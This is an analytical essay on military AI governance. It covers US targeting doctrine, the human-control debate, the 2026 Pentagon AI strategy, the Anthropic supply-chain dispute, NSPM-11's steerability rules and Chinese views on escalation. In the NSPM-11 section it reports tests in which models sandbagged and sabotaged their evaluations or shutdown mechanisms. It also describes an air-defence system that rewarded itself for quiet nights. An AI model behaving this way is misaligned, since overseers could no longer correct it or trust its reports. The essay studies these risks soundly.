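The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases. The commander first sets objectives and priorities. Staff then study and rank potential targets. Next, they compare the weapons and other means that could affect each target. The commander decides and assigns forces. Units then plan and carry out the missions. Finally, staff assess the results, which are used in the next round. Phases can overlap, and the cycle is not always under time pressure.

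Subordinate commanders nominate targets, and the joint force commander or a delegate approves the prioritized list. Lawyers advise on the law of war and the rules of engagement, while civil affairs staff advise on protecting civilians. The 2018 publication already included an appendix called "Targeting Automation".

The six phases suit targets that planners know about in advance. For targets that appear unexpectedly, usually within the current 24-hour period of operations, the 2018 edition provides a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target and engage. AI that initiates actions would save the most time in this sequence, which also gives people the least time to object. If software found a launcher, fixed its position and began tracking it before any officer knew it was there, an officer would join the process when most of the work was done and the launcher was about to move.

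The 2018 edition also instructs commanders to take special care when engaging a target could have political or diplomatic repercussions. This is the closest thing in its summary to a safeguard against escalation. A planner in a slow process can recognize that a radar site belongs to a neutral country or stands next to a nuclear base, but a fast process requires someone to have entered that restriction beforehand and the software to recognize that it applies.

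### Two texts, unequal in rank

The Air Force treats speed as a possible cause of war, while the joint doctrine, according to press reports, presents it mainly as an advantage. Wondrasek quotes the doctrine's aim to "increase the tempo of operations". These positions are compatible because a force may recognize that acting faster is dangerous and still decide that it would lose if it acted more slowly. But doctrine based on this trade-off would need to include guidance on where commanders should slow down, and the press accounts describe none.

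The joint targeting doctrine also has more authority than the Air Force's AI doctrine. The 2018 edition directed commanders to follow it unless "exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise", and gave it precedence over single-service publications in most cases of conflict. The joint doctrine library now describes doctrine more softly, as official advice, so the 2026 edition may be worded less strictly. Even so, an Air Force officer in a joint headquarters would look first to the joint publication. On the public evidence, the explicit warning about escalation is in the Air Force doctrine, which has less authority.

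Tan points out that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous in the field. Changing those rules could remove the human step without altering the weapons' software. Targeting software is also already in use. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every combatant command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining battlefield data and managing operations, and that the Pentagon planned to give it stable long-term funding.

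Army brigades and divisions use their own targeting method, known as decide, detect, deliver and assess. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, finds that Army doctrine also has yet to work out how AI fits into this method, and whether AI can make the cycle faster and more reliable while preserving accountability.

### Does the final decision stay human?

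Commanders answer these concerns by saying that humans make the final decision to fire. During the war with Iran in March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He went on to praise AI for reducing to seconds processes that had taken hours or days. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), opens with his statement and cites an Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven matched targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

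There is a good argument for Cooper's position. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. An officer who sees more of the evidence may make fewer mistakes, even if software selected and arranged it. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also rejects the claim that AI has removed people from targeting, but warns that they may end up only approving what the model proposes.

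Bloomberg's Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check was quietly eroding. If 20 people worked 12-hour shifts and one of them reviewed each target, they would have about 14 minutes per review at 1,000 targets a day and less than three at 5,000. The staffing figure comes from a different setting, and many processed targets never become strikes, but faster software reduces the time for review unless commanders add reviewers or limit the number of targets.

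Some of the objections come from inside the military. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), a law journal article, Major Jason DiNapoli argues for "meaningful human control" of the Pentagon's AI. The directive asks only for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Retired Air Force Lieutenant General David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the most important issue was whether humans would continue to decide on strikes or AI would gain that power.

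The most developed internal criticism comes from the National Defense University, which trains senior officers. *Losing the Loop*, from the university's Institute for National Strategic Studies, describes a decision loop that starts to confirm its own assumptions. For example, software might mistake a warehouse for a command post because many vehicles visit it. After a strike the traffic stops, so the software records a success and gives traffic more weight in its next search. Each round looks more precise while the original mistake spreads. The paper connects this directly to escalation, because commanders who act on such data cause effects they neither intended nor noticed. Having a person approve every strike would not break the loop unless that person had some independent evidence.

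Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September raised similar concerns, warning that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a risk that technology will drive human decisions even where guardrails are tight.

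In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) distinguishes whether a strike would be lawful from whether it would be wise, two questions that a quick approval can merge. A lawful strike can still inflame a third country or split a coalition. No fixed rule determines whether a strike is wise, so that judgment is harder to delegate to a machine and easier to skip under time pressure. Summers accepts that existing oversight must change if targeting happens at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree in advance which judgments humans must make, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as to speed up strikes.

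Wondrasek describes proposals by Eli Talbert to separate the analyst who finds a target from the commander who authorizes the attack, hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded an independent judgment, and require a one-sentence reason. Hiding the score would help with a system like the air-defence battery that displayed doubtful aircraft as certain threats, but only if the analyst could see data the system had not filtered.

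Congress may also require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09, its rules for weapons, to mission-planning software. The requirement is in the House committee's draft defence bill, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension a "big change". It would place binding rules on a part of targeting that now depends largely on doctrine.

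### Who will write the next version

CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends deploying AI decision tools to command centres during real operations, so that officers can develop best practices and give feedback to engineers. This suits the American preference for doctrine based on experience. It also means forces would learn the tools' limits in wartime, and the lessons might not cover a rare failure, such as runaway escalation, until it happened.

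The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could affect whose experience shapes doctrine. US law already makes Special Operations Command responsible for developing doctrine for its own forces. If the new command gets a similar role for uncrewed systems, the officers with the most practical knowledge of how these systems fail will write the guidance. But they will also belong to an organization whose purpose is to use more uncrewed systems, and whose commander may see a human firewall mainly as a delay.

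## The 2026 US military AI strategy and presidential memorandum

Directive 3000.09 and American targeting doctrine mostly address weapons that malfunction, enemies who interfere and officers who trust software too much. AI researchers also worry about alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its makers and users intend. Two binding American texts from 2026 touch on alignment. The defence secretary's AI strategy, from January, mentions "imperfect alignment" without defining it, and a presidential memorandum from June requires something similar to alignment without using the word. Between January and June, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over who controls a model once the armed forces depend on it.

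### A strategy built on speed

On 9 January the Department of War (2026) issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum from Pete Hegseth to senior officials and commanders. Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He starts seven projects and requires the intended users of each to give a first demonstration within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models.

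The Pentagon must also be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. Each new version of a language model is a different model rather than a patch to the old one, so testers have to start again. In 30 days they can run standard evaluations and look for known weaknesses, but they are less likely to find behaviour that appears only after months of use or in situations nobody thought to test. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, though he does not abolish testing.

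The undersecretary for research and engineering is to run a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that Congress has not written into law. The senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 is one such rule. Hegseth doesn't mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure under the deputy secretary, so it is unclear whether the board could waive the review. The board could not do so if Congress wrote the review into law, as the Senate committee's draft defence bill would.

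Hegseth also wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The strategy requires measurements of deployment speed, cycle time, use, effect on missions and the models' "objectivity". None of them covers accidents, near misses or unintended behaviour. A classified annex might include such measures, but the public text gives programme leaders an incentive to field AI quickly and none to discover that a system has gone wrong.

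### What "imperfect alignment" might mean

Hegseth states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This may be a frank statement about AI misalignment, or "alignment" may mean something unrelated here.

If Hegseth meant the phrase in its technical sense, he would be telling the Pentagon to field AI systems whose goals may not quite match those of their users, because waiting is more dangerous. The wording and context support this reading. An AI researcher might describe today's models this way, the phrase appears in a strategy about AI, and the next paragraph discusses the most advanced models. Hegseth also forbids models with ideological "tuning", so he knows that training shapes how a model behaves.

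But "alignment" can also mean that departments have all accepted the same plan, and Hegseth may simply be telling officials not to wait for that. The sentence comes in a paragraph about learning speed and adoption rates, and the order that follows it is about measuring deployment speed. Elsewhere he uses the word only in the policy sense. He describes the strategy as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and says older guidance must be brought into line with the new directives. He also complains about "equities", the Washington term for the interests that each office defends.

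The bureaucratic reading fits the document slightly better, because it matches the other uses of the word and the rest of the paragraph is about delay. The technical reading is still plausible, and the double meaning may be deliberate. Anyone who quotes the sentence as a Pentagon admission about misaligned AI should mention this doubt.

The defence secretary ordered no safeguard against misalignment under either reading. Under the technical reading, he acknowledged misalignment in an official order and accepted the risk. Under the bureaucratic reading, he did not address misalignment, though an official who stops waiting for agreement may also stop waiting for the testers who would have found a problem.

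### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" rule hardened a position that the Pentagon had already taken in its dispute with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The agreement prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could neither enforce these limits technically nor see what the department asked Claude to do.

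In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It objected to autonomous weapons partly on technical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the company's proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

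At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The company refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced the designation, which he made formal on 3 March.

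In his four-page justification, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that the company's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

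The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about loss of control. Anthropic feared that the military would trust a model with a task it could not perform reliably, while the Pentagon feared that the model would stop working because someone at Anthropic disapproved of the task. For the Pentagon, the threat to control came from an American supplier, rather than from a foreign hacker as in Directive 3000.09.

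Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California set aside the designation under the older and narrower law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system. Unrebutted evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before they approve it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing them. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about contract language on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, saying "we are very close here".

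The government won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 procurement security law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. They accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law required deliberate subversion, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of contract terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation.

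By then, according to an Anthropic filing quoted by Law & Crime, Hegseth had abandoned his original justification and now claimed to fear limits that the company might secretly train into Claude before delivery, which "the Department's testing might not catch". Lin's ruling makes this charge against Anthropic look weak, because officials offered no reason to expect sabotage. The concern is more serious when applied to AI models in general, including those that replaced Claude. If the Pentagon's tests could miss a limit that engineers had put into a model on purpose, they could also miss a goal that the model acquired by accident during training.

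Reactions to the rulings followed the sides that commentators had taken in court. Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. CCIA, a computer industry association that supported Anthropic in court, called the appeals ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned of uncertainty for contractors. According to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer said at the May hearing that the government can simply decline to buy a model that does not meet its needs.

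The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

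The Pentagon has largely stopped using Claude. Michael told reporters in September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also admitted that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. Having several suppliers protects the armed forces if one withdraws or falls behind, but it offers less protection against a weakness the models share, and it gives testers more models to evaluate.

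### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, while both cases were pending. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work. They must ensure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the memorandum defines each of those four adjectives.

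A reliable system performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A robust one keeps performing in varied circumstances, including some that its designers did not intend. Both are ordinary engineering standards that address technical failure. Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and results, and then "take corrective action as needed". This resembles the Pentagon's older principle that AI must be governable, although the definition of controllability does not specifically mention switching a system off.

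The memorandum's unusual requirement is steerability, which it defines as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives". Lin's ruling describes alignment techniques as training that makes a model "more reliably follow human values and intentions". The two ideas are close because both concern what a system is trying to achieve, and both apply to its internal workings as well as its visible results. A model that gives acceptable answers while pursuing a different objective could pass a test of reliability, but it would not be steerable under the memorandum's definition.

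Steerability is a power that people have over a system, while alignment is how well the system's goals match what people want. The air-defence battery that rewarded itself for quiet nights was steerable in one sense, since its developers shaped its behaviour very effectively, but they gave it the wrong objective. The definition also doesn't specify who supplies the objectives. Anthropic can steer Claude through training, and the appeals court counted that power as a supply chain risk. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer. Nguyen takes "steerable" to mean steerable to the commander's intent. This interpretation is sensible, but a commander's intent is often much harder to write down than a set of objectives.

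Controllability has a similar weakness, because it depends on accurate monitoring and on the system accepting correction. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, uses "scheming" to describe a model pursuing misaligned goals while hiding its abilities or objectives. It reports that models in test environments have already underperformed on purpose and sabotaged their own evaluations or shutdown mechanisms. It considers such behaviour a warning that a model is not reliable or governable enough for national security work. NSPM-11 requires systems to behave in the opposite way, but does not mention that they might scheme.

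The public memorandum also sets no threshold for deciding when a model is steerable enough. It requires agencies to prioritize research on all four qualities, but sets no budget or deadline. This requirement is the closest any of these American texts comes to ordering work on alignment. A separate provision gives the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verification. If those methods include ways to detect hidden objectives, steerability could become a requirement that a model can fail. Otherwise, officials may have to rely on the developer's description of how it trained the model.

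The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to cover degraded performance and lost data, "including technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks". These are technical failure and seizure by an adversary, the two dangers that dominate Directive 3000.09, which suggests the memorandum was drafted with the same dangers in mind. "AI incident response" appears nowhere else in the public text, so it may belong to the classified annex that the memorandum orders. Machine-speed escalation is missing altogether, and Hegseth's January strategy uses "escalate" to mean referring a problem to a superior.

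If Hegseth did mean misalignment in January, his position is now hard to reconcile with the president's, which takes precedence. NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to bring its policies into line, so an official could cite the president in refusing a model that nobody can steer. But the same official must also make the best models available "without delay".

### The supplier as a threat to control

NSPM-11 also responds to the Anthropic dispute without naming the company. Agencies must use contracts or other means to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Grouping American software companies with foreign enemies is reasonable from a commander's point of view, because losing a targeting system in the middle of a battle does the same harm whoever disabled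 it.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether government approval applies only to modifications or to all the listed actions. Nguyen reads it the second way and sums up the demand as no "kill switches". On the first reading, which is stricter, a supplier could not keep the power to disable a system even if the government agreed.

In civilian products, a developer's ability to withdraw a faulty model is a safeguard. Suppose a company discovers after delivery that its model sometimes conceals uncertainty from users. It could replace the model overnight in a commercial service, but under NSPM-11 it would have to persuade the government to act, and the government would need staff who understood the warning. The clause protects commanders from interference by a supplier by making the government almost entirely responsible for stopping a system that misbehaves.

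It could also discourage suppliers from giving such warnings. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and exceptions can last no longer than a year. Reporting a flaw would not violate those policies, but a company that wanted to restrict how its AI is used because of its concern, as Anthropic did, now knows that it might lose its contracts. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who wrote the other half of the assessment, asks how the United States gains from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

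### What the 2024 memorandum said about risk

NSPM-11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024. NSM-25's full title, as given in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, includes "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence". NSPM-11 does not contain the word "safety".

NSM-25 came with a separate framework for government use of AI. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework prohibited some uses, listed "high-impact" uses that needed closer scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. It sorted AI by purpose, so software for analysing satellite images might need little review, while a system affecting people's rights needed more. NSPM-11 instead lists qualities that every system should have. It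 also forbids agencies to develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorized or unlawful surveillance. It covers more systems than the framework did, but it does not single out high-impact uses for closer scrutiny, and none of its prohibitions concerns weapons or loss of control.

Biden's memorandum also treated the behaviour of advanced models as a security question. It asked the government's AI Safety Institute, part of a civilian standards body, to test such models with their developers' consent. The tests were to cover dangers including a model's capacity to carry out malicious behaviour autonomously. Nothing in NSPM-11's public text acknowledges as explicitly that an AI system might itself become a threat, though the Biden wording could also describe a model that follows a criminal's instructions. Nguyen describes a move from voluntary civilian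 testing to tests that the security agencies run themselves and write into contracts. A contract gives the government more power over a supplier than a voluntary agreement does, but outsiders will probably learn less about the results.

### Supporters and critics

The administration presents NSPM-11 as a way to be both fast and careful. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises "the most advanced, secure, and reliable AI systems" along with responsible use. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomes the memorandum and emphasizes its call for updated military policies and more technical staff. Nguyen, the most persuasive of the supporters, argues that the government needs its own means of deciding what to trust because it depends on technology it did not build and cannot replicate.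 He considers a system assured if officials have tested it before use, monitor it while it runs and can disconnect it when it goes wrong.

Horowitz finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the administration admits, especially in the principle that human commanders remain accountable. He has more doubts about how the policy will be implemented than about its text, because an accountability rule works only if the people enforcing it respect other checks on their power. Both authors want Congress to take a larger role.

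EPIC, a privacy organization, objects that NSPM-11 promises to respect rights without telling agencies how. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), published by Small Wars Journal, similarly finds that the language on accountability is strong but isn't backed by a dedicated oversight body or reporting requirement. The article describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. It also notes that the policy assumes speed and safety can proceed in parallel, whereas earlier rules required a system to meet safety requirements before it could move forward.

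That last criticism is the most important for loss of control. Monitoring a system in use can catch failures that leave visible traces, and fielding it early may reveal them sooner. But monitoring is a poor substitute for prior testing when a single failure could kill many people, or when the system can influence what its monitors see.

### The guidance due by autumn, and a committee on AGI

NSPM-11 leaves most of the detail to later documents. By about 3 September, officials had to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, as well as the still unpublished update of Directive 3000.09. By about 3 October, they had to give the White House a joint strategy on AI risk and the standard testing methods. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that it expected the memorandum's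 principles to become contract requirements for companies.

Some of this guidance may never become public. The annex is classified, the testing methods may be partly classified, and White House officials review both the methods and the risk strategy before any publication. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the public record whether the government has worked out what steerability means in practice.

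In the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress required the defence secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must develop policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists today, including AGI, and for reducing the risks. The Air Force had only told its members to consider AGI, whereas the law requires the department to plan for it. But the committee is not tasked with approving or stopping individual systems, and its report to Congress is not due until 31 January 2027, by which time the Pentagon could have replaced its models several times under the 30-day rule.

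## Chinese military researchers on AI and escalation

Chinese specialists have discussed the danger of escalation between automated forces for years in journals written for their peers. Most of those who discuss it expect AI to make crises harder to contain, but commanders are not required to follow what they write. The binding American texts do not address this kind of escalation, and the Air Force note that warns of it is not binding.

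### Three surveys, two sets of articles

CSET has done much of the English-language research on these journals. Its first survey, *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), covered 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. CSET chose working-level authors because high-level plans are a poor guide to how development proceeds in practice, and because critics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk".

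These researchers were hopeful about AI for finding and striking targets but expected it to undermine strategic stability, the condition in which rival nuclear powers have little reason to strike first. They argued most often that AI could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation and weaken a country's ability to retaliate. They worried especially about American advances: an AI-enabled anti-ship missile, software that finds and exploits weaknesses in networks, and programs that help commanders decide and train. They thought these tools could overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose command systems or leave China less time to respond to an attack.

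CSET also found that the Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes citing outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared their discussions to Cold War fears of a "missile gap". Exaggerated fears can be sincere and still push a country to build faster, and the experts frequently cited the gap with the United States as a reason to accelerate Chinese research.

The second survey is Bresnick's 2024 study of 59 articles published from January 2020 to December 2022. He found them by searching a Chinese database for titles and abstracts that paired AI or machine learning with words such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", or AI with "weapon". Articles on strategic stability are likely to cover whether crises will stay under control, so the search probably favoured authors who worry about escalation.

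The researchers who raise these worries are mostly closer to technical research than to drafting regulations. Their most common affiliation, with 14 mentions, is the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution. The Academy of Military Science, which has traditionally led the drafting of operational regulations, is not among the seven most common.

Later in 2024, Bresnick reviewed "over 50" Chinese articles on AI and future war in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, an essay for the legal and policy site Lawfare. These are almost certainly articles from the 2024 study. According to a CSET notice with the same title, the essay draws on that study, and the number of articles is close to the study's 59. The 2020 survey can overlap with the later work only in articles from 2020. The three publications therefore rest on two sets of just under 60 articles each.

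The second set also relies heavily on a few articles. In his notes, Bresnick cites one 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, whom he identifies as PLA-affiliated, as a source for fears about strategic stability, controllability, over-reliance on AI, unreliable systems and attacks on networks.

### How AI could widen a war

Most of the researchers in Bresnick's review worry that faster operations and delegating decisions to machines could make a conflict spiral out of control. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found the same concern in *PLA Daily*. Takagi, a colonel on Japan's Joint Staff, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023, and reports warnings that military operations could move faster than political leaders can make decisions. In the case of the stray reconnaissance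 plane, two countries were fighting within minutes, so leaders who needed half an hour to assemble would have had no say in starting the war and would have met to discuss how to stop it.

A commander who expects only a few minutes' warning has more reason to strike first or to let software decide. Most scholars Bresnick cites in his 2024 study thought that AI and other new technologies could harm strategic stability, including by making pre-emptive strikes more common.

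If AI software warns a commander of an attack and advises him to disperse his ships, but cannot explain why it expects the attack, he may ignore a correct warning or obey a false one. Some Chinese authors expect officers to distrust AI they cannot understand, while others warn of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes the same opacity between opponents, where neither side can tell what the other's AI is basing its decisions on or predict what it will do next.

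Signals are easier to misread when software may have made the decision. Governments in a crisis move ships and aircraft partly to signal their intentions to each other. A patrol that turns back shows restraint if a captain ordered it, but it may mean nothing if a navigation program was avoiding bad weather. An opponent who cannot tell the difference may mistake a course change for a concession, or a routine manoeuvre for a threat.

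Bad data particularly worries the PLA because it has not fought a war in more than four decades. Its engineers must train military AI partly on data from exercises, which some researchers think lack the scale and intensity of combat. Qian Guixin and Sheng Da of the Dalian Naval Academy reported that the navy still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it. Data from real combat would not entirely solve the problem, because deception and confusion make it hard to label what the sensors recorded. A warning system trained on exercises in which every large launch began an attack might mistake an adversary's missile test for an attack. Some researchers explicitly link biased algorithms to false alarms that could threaten strategic stability.

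The most serious scenario is automated systems reacting to each other. Bresnick quotes experts at the National University of Defense Technology who expect large-scale military AI to "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force make a similar argument, and other authors warn that autonomous systems could push the two sides towards "infinite escalation". Almost every article in the review that addressed AI's role in escalation argued that it would make dangerous spirals harder to control. Many authors also thought AI would make a conventional clash more likely to turn nuclear, a danger linked to the separate Chinese debate about AI in nuclear command.

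Competition could make these faults more common. Some of the experts expect countries to deploy systems before testing them properly, and fear that a malfunction could then start an uncontrolled escalation. Better testing would only partly help. Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang, whose article on autonomous weapons Bresnick cites, argue that nobody can test such a weapon in every situation it might face, and that the tests themselves may be dangerous.

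Professor Shi Haiming of the National University of Defense Technology and two co-authors warn that AI will make it easier for leaders to choose war, whereas some other Chinese researchers blame speed or error for escalation. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the research organization RAND by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), quotes their article. Once a "hegemonic country" deploys autonomous weapons widely, they write, "the threshold for external military action will be lowered". They presumably mean that a government will intervene abroad more readily if it risks fewer of its own soldiers. The US Air Force also warns of a lower threshold for conflict, but its concern is that machines may act before people can stop them.

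In most of these arguments, escalation results from some other loss of control. A technical failure produces a false alarm, or an intruder corrupts the data, and automated forces turn the mistake into a battle. Misalignment appears much less often. Bresnick's 2024 study lists a concern that humans may not be able to fully control AI systems, which could endanger society, but he takes it from two articles on legal regulation, by Du Jin and Zhang Guyue. They appeared in *Academic Exploration* and the *Journal of Karamay*, whose titles suggest no military connection. The *PLA Daily* articles that Takagi read also mention uncrewed weapons acting against their operators' intentions, but this could equally describe misalignment or a faulty guidance system.

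### The PLA theory of war control

These worries conflict with "war situation control", an established idea in Chinese military thought that leaders can steer the course of a crisis or war through careful planning and technology. Bresnick finds that the idea features prominently in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, the textbook of the PLA's National Defence University.

Chinese strategists aim to prevent disaster, but they also believe that a crisis can create opportunities that a well-prepared government can seize. According to Bresnick, achieving political goals appears to take precedence over minimizing the risk of clashes, and official PLA guidance from 2013 states that measured escalation can be useful. The theorists are more optimistic about local conventional wars than about nuclear ones, and they have become more cautious in recent years. Some American researchers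 consider the PLA's thinking on the subject underdeveloped.

Suppose Beijing wants to stop foreign warships from using a strait. It sends aircraft to fly close to them, then fires a missile into empty sea nearby, expecting the other government to withdraw its ships rather than risk a war. For this to work, the foreign commander must recognize the missile as a warning, Chinese leaders must know how he has responded, and their forces must stop when told to. If an automated defence system on one of the ships treats the missile as an attack and fires back, the warning has started an exchange of fire. If Chinese drones lose their data link and carry on with their last instructions, Beijing can no longer offer to stop.

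AI therefore threatens a way of using force that the PLA has valued, as well as the safety of particular weapons. Bresnick concludes that the scholars appear to disagree with existing theory, most of which predates AI. He infers this from comparing two literatures, and he quotes nobody who directly attacks the theory of war control. A supporter of the theory could reply that AI will give leaders a faster and fuller picture of events, so they would learn sooner that a collision was an accident. That would help only if leaders had time to act on the information, and the scholars mostly expect them to have less time.

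China's recent behaviour fits the older confidence better. Beijing cut off military communication with Washington after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, it did not answer calls from the US defence secretary. The two armed forces reopened their channels late that year, but Bresnick saw no indication in September 2024 that Beijing would soon change its approach to crises or its official guidance. Refusing to talk can be a useful way to apply pressure when people on both sides control the pace, but it is much riskier when automated forces are already responding to each other and a call might be the only way to explain a mistake.

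### What officers learn about human control

Mayer (2025) argues in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict and presents human-machine collaboration as a way to gain a decision-making advantage. Mayer calls this a "decisive doctrinal turn". That may be too strong for a textbook, but future senior commanders do learn from it what kind of war to expect.

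Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, reports that participants in the PLA's debate expect joint decision-making by humans and machines to become normal, with AI and officers complementing each other in command. The term "collaboration" doesn't specify when software must wait for a person. It covers both a program that offers three plans and waits for a general to choose one (a human in the loop) and a program that issues orders while the general watches for errors (a human on the loop).

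Views in *PLA Daily* are similarly mixed. Some of the writers Takagi read there wanted a human in the loop because AI does not understand the laws of war and has no morality or empathy, so it might kill civilians indiscriminately. One warned against removing a weapon completely from human control. Others argued that humans would remain the decisive factor in war for the foreseeable future.

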